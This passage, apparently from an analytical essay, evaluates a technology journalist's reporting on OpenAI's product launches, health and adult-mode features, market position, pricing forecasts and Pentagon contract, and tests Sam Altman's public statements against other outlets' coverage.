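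Sullivan's forecast of rapid releases has mostly held. OpenAI said it would keep the same underlying model and work on its faults, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz covered the release of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Sullivan's forecast about secrecy has also held. OpenAI published two smaller models for anyone to download in August 2025, but not its best ones.

It is unclear whether the nonprofit had any part in the decision. Zeff traced the concerns to researchers, and Jain, who works for the company, gave the public explanation. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral", but he was objecting that no government had a say, and he did not discuss the foundation or its safety committee. The committee might have ordered the cancellation or approved it. Managers might also have acted first because they knew the committee could stop them, in which case the attorneys general's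 conditions would have worked without anyone invoking them.

If Kolter's committee insisted on holding the model back, Weissman's prediction was wrong, because the nonprofit restrained the business within a year of the restructuring. If OpenAI's managers made the choice by themselves, he could still be right, because their decision doesn't show whether the nonprofit would have restrained them.

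## How does he report OpenAI's products and test Altman's statements?

When OpenAI launches a model, Sullivan mostly repeats what the company says about it and mentions the risks late or not at all. He is more sceptical about products that involve people's health or children's safety. He is most critical in AI Decoded, where he sometimes compares what Altman said with what OpenAI was doing at the time, as he did in March 2026 when he wrote about OpenAI's Pentagon contract. He had good reason to question Altman's public support for Anthropic that week, but little evidence for his conclusion about the contract's terms.

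### Model launches and their risks

Sullivan's December 2025 report on GPT-5.2 quotes nobody by name, mentions no risks, and doesn't say where he got the scores comparing the model with Gemini 3 Pro. According to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*, OpenAI left rivals' scores off its website but gave some to journalists at a press briefing, so Sullivan may have got the comparison from OpenAI too. He wrote that OpenAI had reportedly rushed the model out to answer Google, but he left out the company's denial at the briefing.

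The next model posed a more obvious risk. In the second-last paragraph of *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex thinks deeper and wider about coding work* (Fast Company, February 2026), Sullivan noted that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "high capability" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for judging dangerous abilities. He did not explain that a model trained to find software vulnerabilities could help attackers as well as defenders. Fortune (2026) made the danger the subject of its report on the same launch, and quoted OpenAI saying that it had no "definitive evidence" the model could fully automate cyberattacks but was taking precautions, including automated monitoring.

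Sullivan's feature on the Codex team came out three weeks later. He had interviewed Glaese, who leads development of the models, but the article doesn't mention the cybersecurity rating. He raised what he called the "glaring question" of what coding agents will do to jobs, especially those of younger engineers. The only answer came from Sottiaux, who runs the product. He said inexperienced engineers could use the tools to find ideas that veterans might miss. Sullivan quoted no young engineer or economist.

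The interviews were not exclusive either. The same fivefold growth in usage that OpenAI had given Sullivan also appeared in Every, and Fortune (2026) ran its own interview with Sottiaux within a week. Sullivan's feature is most useful where it explains why AI models are so good at programming. Sottiaux told him that code either works or doesn't, so developers have a huge supply of problems with checkable answers.

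Both Codex articles also leave out one of OpenAI's most striking claims. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) called the model the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Sullivan's feature said only that coding assistants were increasingly able to help develop the next generation of models, and that this could speed up progress. Yet in March he covered a similar claim by the Chinese start-up MiniMax in *Don’t get too used to ‘subsidized’ chatbot costs* (2026).

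### Health records and adult mode

Sullivan quoted an outside critic in his January 2026 Fast Company article, *OpenAI enters the connected health space with ChatGPT Health*. ChatGPT Health lets people connect their medical records and wellness apps to the chatbot. OpenAI promised to encrypt the data and not to train its models on health conversations. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, said it was crucial to keep this information completely separate from ChatGPT's other memories, especially as OpenAI was exploring advertising. Readers could see that advertising might one day give OpenAI a commercial reason to weaken its promise.

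The article is weaker on the quality of the medical advice. Sullivan reported that more than 260 physicians had helped OpenAI, and that the company tested its health model on HealthBench, an evaluation it had created with doctors. He quoted no independent doctor. His one example of the chatbot helping a patient came from a blog post by Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, who wrote that it had warned her about an antibiotic during a hospital stay. Sullivan did say that the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved the product.

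Sullivan also didn't ask how OpenAI's new health product fit with his own earlier reporting. In December he had written that Altman's "code red" memo would reduce investment in ChatGPT's health information. Five weeks after the memo, OpenAI launched the product, which it said had taken two years to develop. It may have been too nearly finished to stop, or the cut may have been smaller than the reports suggested.

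Sullivan's March 2026 article on "adult mode" concerns a promise Altman made. Altman wrote on X in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" once OpenAI could separate them from children. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*, he promised it for that December. In Fast Company's *OpenAI’s delayed ‘adult mode’ underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026), Sullivan reported that OpenAI had delayed the feature twice. When he contacted the company, it referred him to a statement it had given another newsletter, in which it said it wanted to work on other improvements to ChatGPT first.

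Sullivan looked for a harder problem behind the delay and asked how OpenAI's system, which estimates a user's age from what the person types and creates, could tell a 16-year-old at school from a 19-year-old at college if both discussed the same things. It's a good question, because a wrong estimate can show sexual material to a child or restrict an adult. But better age checks would not have answered every objection. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues* reported that OpenAI's own well-being advisers had warned of emotional overdependence and compulsive use, which can affect adults too.

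Sullivan wrote that OpenAI still expected to launch adult mode that quarter, which had less than three weeks left. Before the end of March, TechFinitive's *So long, Sora* relayed reports that the company had paused the plan.

### His view of OpenAI's position in the market

In a December 2025 column, Sullivan argued that OpenAI could no longer count on having the best models or the most popular chatbot. His main evidence was SimilarWeb's estimate that ChatGPT's share of web traffic had fallen from 87% to 71.3% in a year, while Gemini's had risen from 5.7% to more than 15%. He sensibly preferred this estimate to the companies' own figures, because OpenAI counted weekly users and Google counted monthly ones. But ChatGPT can lose share and still gain users when the market is growing, and web traffic leaves out most of what businesses buy.

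Sullivan was also concerned about OpenAI's finances. Leaked documents and analysts' estimates suggested that the company would lose between $9 billion and $11 billion in 2025, while Altman spoke of as much as $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments over eight years. When the investor Brad Gerstner asked him on a podcast how he justified this, Altman replied, "if you want to sell your shares, I'll find you a buyer". Sullivan presented the reply as an example of the company's cavalier attitude to investors' returns. In August 2026, Fortune wrote that one of the big commitments, OpenAI's data centre deal with Nvidia, had come in $145 billion lower than the press had reported.

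Sullivan suggested that OpenAI might move people off Sora, its video app. A week later he reported that Disney would license its characters for use in Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which made his suggestion look wrong. But on 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close the app. TechFinitive relayed reports that a Disney team had met OpenAI about a joint project the day before and learned of the closure half an hour after the meeting. AI Magazine's *Why is OpenAI Scrapping its AI Video Platform Sora?* reported that Simo had told staff OpenAI could not afford "side quests", a view very close to Sullivan's argument.

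But OpenAI's reasons only partly matched Sullivan's. He wanted the company to concentrate on making ChatGPT the best chatbot. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that OpenAI was prioritizing capital, chips and business products at a time when every leading AI company was short of computing power. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) also linked the decision to a possible IPO.

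The column's biggest weakness is that Sullivan barely discussed Anthropic, mentioning it only in brackets as another probable source of pressure. By April 2026 Anthropic's revenue run rate, meaning its annual revenue if sales continued at their current pace, had reached $30 billion and overtaken OpenAI's, according to the Generative AI Newsletter. Fortune (2025) reported an early sign of this in the same month as Sullivan's column, noting that by some figures Anthropic already had a larger share of business customers than OpenAI. The column's broader point has held up better. Early in 2026, Evans reached much the same view in *How will OpenAI compete?*, arguing that OpenAI had no clear competitive lead and no unique technology or product.

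### The forecast that AI will get more expensive

In December Sullivan had called OpenAI an aggregator, a kind of company that puts off making money until later. In his newsletter of 19 March 2026, he wrote that investors were covering much of the cost of chatbots, and that prices for customers would "almost certainly go up" once those investors wanted a return. He compared this to Uber, which used venture capital to keep fares low, then raised them by 50% to 80% between roughly 2018 and 2022. He noted that Khosla Ventures and Sequoia Capital had backed Uber and now backed both OpenAI and Anthropic.

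Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) had made the same comparison a week earlier, under a similar headline. It also reported that new models were generally getting faster and cheaper, which complicates the argument. Uber has to pay a driver for every trip, and drivers don't get cheaper each year. If the computing behind a given answer gets cheaper, an AI company could become profitable without charging more for that answer. People's bills may still rise if they use AI more or choose more powerful models.

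So far the evidence for Sullivan's forecast that prices will rise comes mainly from business and professional users. Tedium (2026) reported in April that GitHub would charge for its Copilot coding assistant by usage, which costs heavy users more. In June a Fortune headline suggested that AI's "free-for-all era" might be ending as companies considered the cost. Neither shows that an ordinary chatbot subscription has become more expensive. Sullivan also didn't say when prices would rise or by how much, so his forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

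### The Pentagon contract

Sullivan's most direct test of Altman's word is Fast Company's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal once again calls Sam Altman’s credibility into question* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted guarantees that it would not use them for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. When their talks failed, OpenAI took the work. Sullivan's account, with one date corrected, runs as follows:

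- **Wednesday 25 February:** Altman has reportedly begun talking to the Pentagon about a contract that would let OpenAI replace Anthropic as the supplier of AI for classified work.
- **Friday 27 February:** Altman backs Anthropic in a company meeting and on the business channel CNBC. The Trump administration effectively blacklists Anthropic, and Altman announces OpenAI's own agreement on X.
- **Sunday 1 March:** Altman writes that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did".
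- **Monday 2 March:** Altman says the Pentagon has agreed to more explicit wording on domestic surveillance.

Sullivan dated OpenAI's announcement of its Pentagon deal to the day after Anthropic missed the Pentagon's deadline, which would mean Saturday. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) and *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) both put it on Friday. Sullivan also contradicted himself later, describing OpenAI as rushing to finish on the same day Anthropic lost its deal. The error doesn't hurt his argument. *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Altman publicly supported Anthropic only hours before announcing his own deal, which makes the contrast between the two sharper.

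The Wednesday date matters more because it means Altman was already negotiating when he spoke up for his rival Anthropic, but Sullivan wrote "reportedly" and did not name the source. Even if the date is right, it doesn't prove bad faith, because Altman could support Anthropic's limits and still want the contract, provided he held out for the same limits. Whether he was hypocritical therefore depends largely on what OpenAI agreed to.

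Sullivan wrote that the evidence "strongly suggests" OpenAI had accepted the same or similar wording that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic at the last minute. In his view, the Pentagon was promising "in a completely non-binding way" not to use the models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. His main reason was that Anthropic's lawyers had failed to get firm guarantees in weeks of negotiation, so it seemed odd that OpenAI's could get them in days. He also cited a report in The Information that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called OpenAI's negotiations "safety theater". Amodei knew what the Pentagon had offered his company, but he had also just lost the business to OpenAI.

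This is a reasonable suspicion, but "strongly suggests" is too strong. Sullivan quoted none of the contract's wording to support it. A quick agreement fits his explanation, but the Pentagon may also have been readier to compromise because it had just lost its supplier. Fortune (2026) reported a third explanation from OpenAI, that it had secured the same restrictions in a different way. The Intercept (2026) was sceptical of this too, and told readers not to expect proof.

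In his newsletter, Sullivan paraphrased Altman's announcement as a guarantee that nobody would use OpenAI's models for autonomous weapons. In the post, which The Intercept quotes, Altman promised "human responsibility for the use of force, including for autonomous weapon systems". That is a weaker commitment, because a commander could take responsibility for a weapon that chooses its own targets, so the promise doesn't clearly rule such weapons out. Sullivan could have quoted Altman's words to show that OpenAI had settled for less than Anthropic wanted.

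Sullivan's point about surveillance is a stronger criticism than calling the terms non-binding. Altman said the new wording drew on existing US law, and Sullivan asked whether Anthropic had objected to surveillance programmes that the law already allowed. If so, the clause could be binding and still add little, since it would forbid only what was already illegal. The change also suggests that the original wording gave less protection than Altman had implied, although it shows that the Pentagon was willing to revise its terms for OpenAI.

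### What Altman admitted

Ha reports in *OpenAI reveals more details about its agreement with the Pentagon* that Altman conceded the deal was "definitely rushed" and that "the optics don't look good". In a staff memo he posted on X, Altman wrote that he had wanted to calm the dispute and prevent something worse, but that it "just looked opportunistic and sloppy".

Altman said the deal "looked" opportunistic and sloppy, but the headline of Nolan (2026), *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, refers to an "opportunistic and sloppy" deal, as if he had described the agreement itself that way. Sullivan quoted the full sentence and correctly described it as an admission that the timing was a bad look. But he then counted it among his reasons for thinking that the terms were weak, though it doesn't support that conclusion. The reaction inside OpenAI was more telling. Aidan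 McLaughlin, a research scientist there, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it" (Nolan, 2026).

Sullivan worked from Altman's public statements and other outlets' reporting, and nothing in the newsletter suggests that he had his own sources on the negotiations. He doesn't seem to have favoured Anthropic from the start. A week earlier, he had published an article headlined "Anthropic's autonomous weapons stance could prove out of step with modern war".

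### Later questions about Altman's credibility

The words "once again" in the newsletter's headline placed the Pentagon deal in a longer history that includes the board's 2023 charge that Altman was not candid. A month later, The New Yorker published a much fuller investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, based on about 100 interviews. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of staff memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Sutskever and Amodei were among those who compiled the memos. Amodei therefore already doubted Altman when he worked at OpenAI, long before the Pentagon dispute, so his "safety theater" remark is harder to dismiss as a competitor's complaint.

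In May 2026 Altman testified in Musk's lawsuit, where Musk's side tried to portray him as deeply untrustworthy. Semafor reported that Republican lawmakers were also looking into Altman's personal investments, after The Wall Street Journal wrote that he had sought to have OpenAI back companies he held a stake in. QOSHE's listing of Sullivan's columns stops in March, so it doesn't show whether Sullivan covered any of this.

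In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (15 September 2026), Altman said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Within two weeks the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its test results, so on that occasion it did what he had said it should.
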